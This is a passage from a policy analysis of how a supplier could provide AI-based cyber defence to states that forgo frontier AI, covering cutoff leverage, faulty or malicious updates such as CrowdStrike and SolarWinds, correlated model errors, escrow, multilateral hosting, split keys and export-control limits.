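The delivery method determines how much the supplier can take away. A supplier that shares outputs can only withhold future patches, which is a weak threat for widely used software.

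Patches the recipient has already installed reduce the harm of a cutoff only a little. In the example with no possibility of restarting, the highest yearly chance of cutoff the recipient could accept rises from 4.8% to about 5.5% if half of the help's value lasts through the first year after a cutoff, a quarter through the second, and so on.

A hosted service gives the supplier the most leverage, because the supplier can suspend it within minutes and restore it just as quickly. But the supplier might not carry out the threat. Closing a national cyber agency's account would expose hospitals whose patients had no part in breaking the agreement, and attackers who got in might then attack the supplier's own country. The threat is a weaker deterrent if the government using the service expects the supplier to hesitate.

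A threat to impose smaller penalties is easier to believe than a threat of full withdrawal. The supplier could move the recipient agency to a lower access tier, cut its allowance of scans or stop its early warnings, while continuing to send urgent patches and disease alerts. The agreement could exempt those patches and alerts from every penalty, which would also reassure states considering joining.

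A supplier that hands over a model loses most of its leverage, because it can then withhold only later versions. Transfer therefore appeals to a state that fears losing support, but it is risky if the supplier fears that the state will cheat. Both might accept a mixed offer in which the state permanently keeps a narrow detection model and has access to a hosted repair service only while it complies with the agreement.

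### Narrowing the power to withdraw

A supplier can keep the power to punish a breach and still give up much of its freedom to leave for other reasons. The easiest concession is to promise notice before leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. An agreement on defensive AI could require similar notice from a supplier that wants to stop helping.

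Advance notice of a cutoff is most valuable to a state that can use the time to rebuild. In the joining model, a state that needs five years to restart would accept a yearly chance of cutoff of up to 11.6% without notice. If it gets a year's notice, keeps the help during that year and may start rebuilding at once, that limit rises to about 18%. For a state that can never restart, the limit rises only from 4.8% to 5.6%.

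A year's notice would be too long if someone were using the service to attack a power grid. The agreement would need to list the grounds for faster action, such as a confirmed project to build frontier AI, refusal to admit inspectors, or use of the service in an attack. It could also exclude specific grounds, including trade disputes and votes at the United Nations. The hardest case is a newly discovered danger in the model itself, for which the recipient is not to blame. The agreement might then let the supplier suspend that model for a short fixed period but require it to offer an older one in the meantime.

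Someone also has to decide whether a listed ground for withdrawal exists. If the supplier decides alone, it can describe almost any quarrel as a breach. The November 2025 draft gives this decision to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The Council needs consensus to act, so neither country could use it to punish a third state without the other's agreement, but each could block a finding against itself or a friendly state. A panel that included recipients, or independent experts approved by both sides, would better suit a state that forgoes frontier AI.

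Outside findings take time, but the draft tries to keep disputes short by giving an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body can change certain limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. A similar rule would work well for suspensions, allowing a supplier to suspend a suspected account at once but requiring it to restore the account after 30 days unless the panel had found a breach.

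The supplier might still ignore these rules, so the agreement needs a penalty for that too. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests agreeing on consequences in advance, such as sanctions or the loss of valuable assets held by a third party. The agreement could also release the recipient from its promise. That would be fair to the recipient, but one supplier's misconduct could then free thirty states to resume frontier development at once, which would harm countries that had kept their word. Compensation large enough to pay for a replacement service would be safer.

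## How one supplier's faulty update can disable many countries at once

Even a supplier that keeps all its promises can disable a state's defences by accident. Three features that make defensive software effective also make its failures severe. The software has deep access to the computer, because it has to stop a malicious program before that program runs. It receives new instructions constantly, because attackers keep changing their methods. It also runs on nearly every machine the customer wants to protect. If 20 states that forgo frontier AI used one supplier, a single bad file could reach all of them within an hour.

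### The file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that runs partly in the kernel, or core, of the Windows operating system. A Windows specialist told Channel Dive that software in the kernel can inspect a new program and stop it before it does anything, while ordinary software is notified only afterwards. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

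CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, which go through Microsoft's certification tests, and between versions it sends out small content files that describe new attacks, much like signatures. CrowdStrike treats these files as data, not code, so it can send new ones without having the program recertified.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature added in February 2024, which detects attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The first files CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked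 normally.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file with a real criterion in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved the file because it was also designed as if the program would supply 21 values. When the program tried to read the 21st value on customers' machines, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. It did not check the length of the list, much as the water utility's control program does not check the length of messages.

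CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, often before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But these included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals, stock exchanges, government agencies and emergency services. Channel Dive reports losses of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms), a figure that leaves out governments, smaller businesses and most foreign companies.

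### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing length check within a week and began to test every field with real criteria. It now sends each content file to a small group of machines first, watches for problems, and then releases it to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files, whereas before the failure they could delay only new versions of the program. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

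Microsoft has set itself the harder task of letting security products work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected security companies a private preview of the necessary tools in July 2025. In November, Microsoft announced that it was moving antivirus enforcement out of the kernel and tightening its certification of drivers, according to Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025). Microsoft also told security companies to release updates gradually.

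Channel Dive describes the move as still in its early stages, with about a dozen security companies working closely with Microsoft and no public date for the finished tools. Caution is justified because security software outside the kernel runs more slowly and is easier for malicious programs to switch off. Tony Anscombe of ESET, one of the security companies taking part, expects some products to stay in the kernel. A restraining state that accepts a supplier's security software should therefore assume that a bad update could still crash its computers.

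### The same average, a different worst year

Sharing a supplier makes states' defences more likely to fail at the same time, but it does not change the average number of failures. Suppose each of 20 states has a 2% chance each year of receiving an update that disables its defences. The expected number of state failures is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year, whether all 20 use one supplier or each has its own.

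In the last column of the table, harm is assumed to grow with the square of the number of states that fail in the same year, so one failure causes 1 unit of harm and 20 cause 400.

| Arrangement | Expected state failures a year | Chance that any state fails | Chance that all 20 fail | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all 20 | 0.4 | 2% | 2% | 8 |
| Four independent suppliers, five states each | 0.4 | 7.8% | 1 in 6 million | 2.1 |
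| Twenty independent suppliers | 0.4 | 33% | Practically zero | 0.55 |

With one supplier, every state's defences fail together about once in 50 years. With 20 suppliers, at least one state's defences fail in about one year in three, but its neighbours can usually help. The square rule is only an assumption, but simultaneous failures probably cause disproportionate harm, because states cannot lend each other engineers when all of them need repairs. Attackers also know that every state's defences are down.

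Using four suppliers removes most of the risk that every state is disabled at once. Using twenty might work less well than the table suggests, because small suppliers may test less carefully. If each supplier had a 5% chance of failure each year, the average number of states disabled per year would rise from 0.4 to 1.

The suppliers also have to be independent. If a tenth of each supplier's failures came from a component they all used, such as the same cloud provider, the chance that all 20 states failed together would be at least 0.2% a year. That is a tenth of the risk with one supplier, but far more than the table's "practically zero". Suppliers of defences made with AI could also fail together because they use the same model, or because their different models make the same errors.

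### When the model makes the same mistake everywhere

The CrowdStrike failure was obvious within minutes, but an AI model can fail unnoticed, for example by overlooking the same kind of flaw in 20 countries' tax systems. It could also write the same bad repair, such as a length check that is off by one, for many programs. A state could guard against these failures by having a second supplier's model search the same code or review the repairs. How much that helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

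General tests show that different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

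Even these figures may understate the risk that every model fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but a state should not infer from a modest correlation between two models that a large group will always include one that succeeds.

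Programming tests are closer to the work of repairing software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of one missile-defence program and ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many versions had made the same geometrical mistake. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

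In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. No pair of models beat the best single model.

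### How much a second model adds

Two studies from 2026 tested the search for flaws directly. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to rediscover 95 known flaws. All ten missed the same 11, nine of which were in programs written in C, an older language common in basic internet software. Running the best model four times found 65 flaws, while running four different models once each found 68 on average. A real search would be harder, because the researchers told the models which files to examine. None of the models was at the frontier, and the researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools.

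Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without telling them where to look. Seven models found 70 different flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Only 16 of the 70 were found by more than one model. When the researchers ran GPT-6 Sol again with various analysis tools, it found 76 flaws that no model had found in the first round, so much of the difference between models may come from chance, because their searches were unfinished. A state might therefore gain nearly as much by running one good model several times as by running several models.

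The Windows test also shows that several models together can miss most flaws. Microsoft repaired 228 flaws in these parts of Windows during the following nine months, and the seven models' findings matched only 58 of them. A restraining state that used all seven would still have missed about three-quarters of the flaws.

Older evidence on using a second model to write repairs is discouraging. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two flaws that one model could repair when the other 13 could not. Today's models are much better at writing repairs, but the result suggests that a second model seldom succeeds where several others have failed.

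A second model may be more useful for rejecting bad repairs. If two models each wrongly approve 10% of bad patches and their errors are independent, both will approve 10% × 10% = 1%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both approve is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the general form of this equation and measures ρ for models judging whether statements are true. By one method, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, two reviewers would both approve 4.2% of the bad patches if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. Adding a second reviewer therefore helps much more than choosing it from a different family. In the paper's measurements,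 using models from different families had no consistent effect on how many false statements both accepted, because the models' accuracy mattered more. A state should therefore choose the most accurate reviewer it can get, and still test the patch on a real machine.

### An update that carries an attack

Attackers can also use a supplier's updates to get into its customers' systems. In 2019 hackers broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. In February 2020 they inserted a hidden entry point into a new version of Orion as the company was building it. SolarWinds then digitally signed the altered update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers then broke into nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. The United States blames Russia's foreign intelligence service.

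A digital signature proves that a file came from the supplier, but it cannot show whether someone tampered with the file before the supplier signed it. Local testing would not have helped much either, because the hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. A customer that tested the update for a week might have seen nothing wrong.

A company that protected 20 governments would be a very attractive target for such an attack. The supplier's own government might also be tempted to use the updates for spying. As a precaution, two organisations in different countries could separately build each update from the same source code and compare the results. This would reveal code inserted during the build, but not code hidden in the source. The check would not work for a new AI model, because the recipient has no practical way to repeat the training.

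### Control of updates under each method

The CrowdStrike failure began with a form of output sharing, a file of attack patterns that installed automatically. Output sharing can therefore be risky, even though it seems the most cautious way to help because the recipient gets no AI. This is why the table lists signatures separately from patches.

| What changes | Who decides when | Can the recipient test it first? | How to undo it |
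|---|---|---|---|
| A patch | The recipient, unless it has turned on automatic installation | Yes, with spare equipment | Reinstall the old version, which still has the flaw |
| A signature | Usually the supplier | Only if the supplier allows a delay | Delete it, if the machine still starts |
| A hosted model | The supplier | Only if the supplier runs the old and new versions side by side | Ask the supplier to restore the old version |
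| A transferred model | The recipient | Yes, in private | Load the old weights |

A bad change to a hosted model is less likely to stop the pumps, because the model returns findings and draft repairs that staff can check first. The greater risk is that the model gets worse at finding flaws without anyone noticing. The national cyber agency could catch this by running the model after every change on a private set of programs with known flaws. It would then know within a day if the model missed flaws it used to find.

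Some hosted services can do immediate damage. If a DNA-screening service added a harmless and very common sequence to its hazard list, companies in every member state could have to delay thousands of ordinary orders, including some for hospitals. The host could correct the list centrally within minutes, which is easier than repairing millions of crashed computers.

### Staged release and the need for speed

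Staged release would probably have contained the CrowdStrike failure, because the first machines to receive the update would have crashed almost at once. It works less well when an update causes trouble only after weeks, as in the SolarWinds attack.

If a supplier that serves several states sends an update to one small country first, a fault could disable all of that country's defences at once. It would be fairer and safer to start with 1% of the machines in every state, and to put the main and backup systems of each hospital or waterworks in different update groups.

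Every stage also leaves the remaining machines without the update for longer. The PaperCut attacker took only hours to get from the patch to a break-in, so a release spread over three days could leave the last group open to attack for most of that time.

Suppose that one update in 2,000 would disable the utility's computers, that waiting a day would reveal the fault, and that an outage would do as much harm as a successful attack. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance that the update would stop an attack on the utility that day is below 1 in 2,000. The chance may well be higher for a flaw that attackers are already using widely, so the utility should install that patch at once. For most other flaws, it can wait a day. An agreement could therefore provide a fast route for patches to flaws under attack and a slower one for all other updates.

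### Testing, rollback and the right to refuse

**Local testing** catches problems that the supplier could not foresee, such as a conflict with the local contractor's old program. It takes more staff than a small response team has, and AI is adding to the work. By Mosk's estimate, each organisation with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 23 more flaws of above-median impact a month than before, or about 300 more a month across the 13 organisations in the study. Several restraining states could share a laboratory with copies of their most important systems, but each state would still have to test anything unusual itself.

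**Rollback** means returning to the last version that worked. A crashed computer can do this only if the old version is stored on it, and it should switch back automatically after a few failed starts. Rollback also restores any flaw the update had fixed, so the utility would then need a temporary filter against overlong messages.

**A right to refuse updates** protects a state against malicious updates as well as faulty ones. The right is of little use if the supplier stops supporting the old version the next day, so the agreement should require support for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and state that refusing an update is not a breach. A state might refuse out of habit or suspicion, leaving flaws open that attackers could use to reach its neighbours. Refusal could therefore require a written reason and expire after a month unless the state renewed it.

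Asking states to consent to every signature would be impractical, because many would be out of date before anyone replied. A state could instead consent in advance to signatures that have passed through a staged release, and insist on approving anything that runs in the kernel or controls physical equipment.

A state could also split the machines in its most important systems between two suppliers' security products. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of a disabling update in a year, the chance that both fail in the same year falls to 0.04%, although the chance of losing half the machines rises to almost 4%. A hospital can keep working with half its computers. But a team of six would have to learn two products, so the state should probably do this only where a total failure would endanger lives.

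## Whether escrow or multilateral hosting can prevent a unilateral cutoff

Using two suppliers protects a hospital against a bad update from one of them, but offers much less protection against a government that can order both to stop serving foreigners on the same day. A state could prepare for such an order by having a supplier leave a copy of its model with a third party (escrow), or by having several states run the service together (multilateral hosting).

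### How ordinary software escrow works

The water utility could have used escrow when it hired the local contractor fifteen years ago. The state of Virginia's technology agency explains the arrangement to government buyers in VITA's *Source code escrow*. It has four steps:

1. The contractor deposits the program's source code and documentation with an escrow agent, a company that specialises in keeping such material, and adds every later version.
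2. The agent or another engineer verifies the deposit by checking that the files are complete, building the program from them and testing it.
3. The contract lists the events that entitle the utility to the code, such as the contractor's bankruptcy or the end of support.
4. If one of these events happens, the agent releases the code. The utility may then use it for agreed purposes, such as maintaining and updating the program.

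Escode, an escrow company, warns that after the release, customers such as the utility must still read the code, rebuild the program and install it themselves, and recommends testing these steps beforehand. For software used over a network, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) suggests adding a further condition for release, that the service has been unavailable for longer than the contract allows.

These release conditions are meant for a supplier that fails or loses interest. In June 2026 Anthropic was solvent and wanted to serve its customers, but its government forbade it. A contract could require release after, say, 14 days without service for any reason, and the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 would have met that condition. But the same government could have ordered the escrow agent not to release anything.

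### Why a model is harder to deposit

The contractor's program runs on a computer the utility already owns, but a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about $1 million of servers, specialists to run them, and the software that lets the model search code and test repairs. The recipient would have to buy the chips before a cutoff, because the government that stopped the service could also block chip sales.

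A deposited model also becomes outdated. Even if the supplier deposited each new version on the day of its release, the deposits would stop when the service was cut off. Open-weight models were about half a year behind closed ones in late 2026, so about six months after the last deposit the recipient could download an equally good model. Escrow of a frontier model therefore gives the recipient roughly half a year to find another supplier. That would easily cover a suspension like the one in June, but not a permanent cutoff.

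Each deposit also creates another copy that could be stolen. The agent cannot just lock the file away, because verifying it means running the model, which requires suitable chips and staff with access to them. A stolen frontier model could help attackers anywhere, whereas theft of the contractor's program would do mostly local damage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and places escrow among its more speculative options.

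Some materials are much safer to put in escrow than a frontier model. A supplier could deposit finished patches, the source code of its repair tools and a narrow detection model. The national cyber agency could add its own scan reports, encrypted with a key only it holds. A response team of six might find these deposits more useful than model weights it cannot run.

### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

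The closest precedent for escrow between states is a reserve of reactor fuel meant as a last resort for states whose normal supply has failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, owns the reserve and keeps it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which suits the most common type of reactor and could power a large city for three years.

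In 2006, the investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered $50 million for the reserve on condition that others gave $100 million, according to The Astana Times. The first uranium arrived 13 years later, in October 2019. Donors including the European Union, the United States, Kuwait and Norway initially pledged $150 million, which the IAEA expected to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. Kazakhstan contributed the site.

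A state that wants fuel from the reserve must meet five conditions, which the IAEA publishes:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants.
- It cannot buy the fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections there.
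- It has an agreement that puts the supplied uranium under inspection.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the board informed. The state pays the full cost of replacing the uranium. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without specific permission.

No state had asked for any of the uranium by August 2024, according to the plant's operator, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). This may mean that the reserve discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, or that the commercial market was reliable enough without it. Either way, nobody has tested whether the IAEA would deliver during a serious political dispute. A neutral custodian still appeals to negotiators. In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May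 Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had been mentioned as a possible holder of Iran's uranium.

Several features of this arrangement would suit an AI reserve. An international body owns the stock, so the original seller cannot simply recall it. The board approved the conditions before any crisis, and one official applies them, which should be faster than a vote among governments. Eligibility depends on inspections, much as eligibility for an AI reserve would depend on a state keeping its promise to forgo frontier AI.

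The comparison fails because model weights, unlike reactor fuel, are not used up. A state that breaks the rules after receiving fuel has to come back for more, and the IAEA can refuse. A state that receives a model's weights can keep them for good and copy them for others. Charging for a replacement would not limit the number of releases either, because another copy costs almost nothing. A frontier model also loses its advantage in months, whereas uranium keeps for years in its cylinders.

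NTI stresses that the fuel bank leaves every country free to build its own enrichment plant, though it hopes they will choose not to. By contrast, a state that forgoes frontier AI gives up the right to build its own, so it has more reason to insist on a reserve that works.

### SWIFT and the limits of shared ownership

Joint ownership alone may not stop a powerful government from cutting off a participant. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries the messages they use to arrange cross-border payments. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks because European Union law required it to. It reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

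In 2018 the United States left that agreement and restored its sanctions. The EU objected and barred European companies from complying with many of them. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. But American officials had threatened it with sanctions, and its owners included banks that depended on the American market. A law that applied in the host country was not enough to protect the service from outside pressure.

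SWIFT's experience with mirrored data is also discouraging. It used to keep copies of its messages at centres in the Netherlands and the United States so that it could continue if one failed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed payment records from the American centre. SWIFT later reorganised its network so that messages sent within Europe stayed out of that centre.

*Sovereign by necessity?* applies the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman to frontier AI. They distinguish the power of a state at the hub of a network to shut others out (the chokepoint effect) from its power to watch their traffic (the panopticon effect). A design that removes the power to shut others out can strengthen the power to watch them. If an AI service is mirrored at five sites, it may keep running with only one of them, but a compromise of any one may also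 be enough to expose the water utility's code.

### Sharing control of an AI service

**A neutral host** would run the supplier's model in a country outside the dispute, perhaps under an international body whose property the host government had promised not to seize. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term. It did not say that the body would hold the weights. If the body only coordinated scans and repairs while Anthropic ran the model, the American government could still cut off the service by ordering Anthropic to stop providing it.

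**Mirrored sites** in several countries would remove the dependence on one host. At the earlier estimate of $773,000 a year for two servers and their staff, five sites would cost about $3.9 million a year, or $129,000 for each of 30 member states. That is cheap, but capacity could be a problem. If each site could manage 25 long searches a day and four of the five closed, the 30 states would have less than one search a day each. The sites would need spare machines or an agreement to serve hospitals and waterworks first.

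**A jointly owned model** would go further, because no single company could withdraw it. Abecassis and colleagues would give their middle-power partnership a few main research sites and let its founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for all members or publish them. They argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on a blanket refusal to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the partnership could either offer such a model to users through an API or give it to a licensed organisation in each member state, which would then serve local users. The second option makes access harder to cut off but puts the weights in many more places.

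States that forgo frontier AI could not help train such a model, but the treaty could let them buy a permanent licence to a supplier's older model and own the version they adapted for defence. That model would be less capable than the blueprint envisages, but nobody else could retire it.

**Split keys** can be added to any of these designs. The supplier encrypts the weights and divides the key among custodians in different countries, so that none of them can unlock the model alone. In the simplified version of SecureDNA's service, all three key servers have to respond, so any one of them could stop the service. A better scheme would let the service continue when some servers don't respond.

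### Five custodians and one key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and the supplier hides it in the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five custodians receive the heights of the curve at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three custodians can reconstruct the curve and read off the key, which is its height at x = 0, but two cannot, because many curves of this type pass through any two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

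Suppose each custodian independently has a 10% chance of refusing in a crisis. If three must agree for the service to run, it stops only when at least three refuse:

P(stop) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With one host, the chance would be 10%. The rule could be looser or stricter, but loosening it makes the key easier to steal as well as to use. The last column of the table assumes that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each custodian's share, again independently.

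| Custodians who must agree | Chance that the service stops | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One host with the whole key | 10% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | Practically zero |

Requiring three of five beats a single host on both counts, but these figures assume that the custodians decide independently, and a determined government would put pressure on all of them at once. Suppose each custodian still has a 10% chance of refusing, but there is a 5% chance of an American threat that makes all five refuse together, and their other refusals are independent. The service then stops with a probability of about 5.1%, six times the earlier figure.

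The choice of custodians therefore matters more than their number. With a three-of-five rule, no government should have decisive influence over more than two custodians, because three can stop the service or unlock the weights. Custodians that all need American chips, cloud contracts or dollar payments count as one group, even on different continents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar doubt about splitting the key to a national identity register, because the key-holders would in practice still be state appointees, whose independence would depend on institutions rather than mathematics.

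The same paper warns that a service can fail because too few key-holders are available, and that replacing and recovering keys across many institutions is costly. An agreement could reduce the risk from absent custodians by reversing the default, so that the service continued unless three of the five ordered it to stop. Stopping the service would still take three deliberate refusals, but a custodian who had lost a key or was away would no longer count as refusing. However, whoever ran the computers might disconnect them to block the stop order.

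Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once three custodians have unlocked the model on an ordinary server, the server's operator can copy it, and the other custodians' refusals no longer matter. Sealed hardware would have to protect the model from then on.

### The June order applied to each design

The order of June 2026 required a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, according to Mayer Brown. Under an escrow arrangement, sending the weights from California to an agent in Switzerland would be an export, sending them on to the restraining state would be a re-export, and handing them to that state's embassy in Switzerland could be an in-country transfer. American export law can still apply to American software after it leaves the country, so it could still restrict the release of weights held abroad.

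Encryption would not solve this problem. American rules exempt some transfers of securely encrypted files, but giving someone the key counts as giving them the file if the giver knows the key will provide access. A custodian who supplied a share of the key during an American ban could therefore be taking a legal risk.

Escrow may even be easier to ban than a login, because releasing the weights transfers the software itself and not just its answers.

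The table assumes that an American company made the model, except in the fourth row, and that a similar order covered it.

| Design | Model | Chips | Staff | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with an agent abroad | Release would need a licence | Installed chips keep working; replacements may need a licence | Americans could not help with the release | Stop |
| Neutral host abroad | Could run if the host defied the order | As above, and defiance might cost the host its chip supply | Americans would have to stop work | Stop |
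| Mirrored sites | Sites in the United States would stop; others would have to choose | Exposed at every site that uses American chips | As above | Stop |
| Model that other states made and own | An order to one American company would not cover it, but a wider rule might | Exposed if the chips are American | Americans might need permission to take part | Continue if the owners can make them |
| Split keys | Custodians might need a licence to supply their shares | Depends on where the model runs | Custodians with American ties are exposed | Stop |

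Only joint ownership keeps the updates coming, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that sufficient computing power in practice requires American processors, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 shows that a government could go further and control the models themselves. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it would have covered the weights of certain advanced models produced abroad on chips made with American technology, with exceptions for companies based in some allied countries. A later administration could write a similar rule.

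Publishing a model's weights is the surest legal protection against a cutoff, since American export controls generally do not apply to software that anyone can download, and the 2025 rule exempted open-weight models. A supplier could publish the weights of a narrow detection model and do without an escrow agent, but publishing those of a frontier model would give attackers everything the escrow was meant to keep from them.

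A host abroad could defy an American order, since American officials would not physically control its data centre. But they could deny the host chips, threaten its banks and fine any American company that helped it. SWIFT gave in to similar pressure even though doing so conflicted with European law.

### What the supplier's government would have to promise

A supplier state can remove most of these obstacles only by giving permission before a dispute begins. One nuclear precedent is a British-led proposal, which the IAEA lists alongside the reserve in Kazakhstan, to assure customers that commercial enrichment contracts would not be interrupted. A comparable promise for defensive AI would need at least these parts:

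- An export licence, granted when the treaty takes effect, for the deposit, its release, any later transfer between named sites, and the use of the keys.
- Permission for named engineers, including foreigners, to run and repair the service.
- A guaranteed supply of replacement chips for those sites, up to the treaty's limit on computing power.
- A duty to deposit each new version within a fixed time, and to keep supplying urgent security fixes during a dispute.
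- A promise not to punish custodians, banks or cloud companies for carrying out a release that the treaty allows.

The government could keep the right to suspend these permissions on the grounds listed in the treaty, if an outside panel agreed. It would have to write the permissions into domestic law, because a licence that an official can revoke by letter would leave the recipient in the same position as Anthropic's customers in June.

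The United States has asked for something similar itself. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), emerging federal procurement standards require AI companies to give the government irrevocable rights of use. American negotiators would therefore find it hard to dismiss the same request from a restraining state as unreasonable, though they could reply that their government is better able to protect the weights.

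Even a legal promise may not convince everyone. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can change with its leaders, so a sincere promise today may not bind the next government. They distinguish measures that leave a state worse off for breaking a promise from measures that make breaking it difficult or impossible. An export licence is the first kind. A working model on computers abroad, with chips and keys already in place, is closer to the second, although the supplier can still withhold the next version.

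Satellite navigation suggests that some states will want their own alternative whatever the supplier promises. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. A restraining state has given up the option of building its own frontier AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to combine assured access to foreign models with cheaper domestic ones, often adapted from open-weight models, and suggests that having this domestic capacity may deter a cutoff. A restraining state could do the same within its treaty's limits.

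The state could also test the arrangement in advance. Once a year, the custodians could unlock the deposited model for a day on the backup servers, and the cyber agency's own staff could use it to search the water utility's code. The drill would reveal a missing key, an expired licence or a broken server while the normal service was still running.
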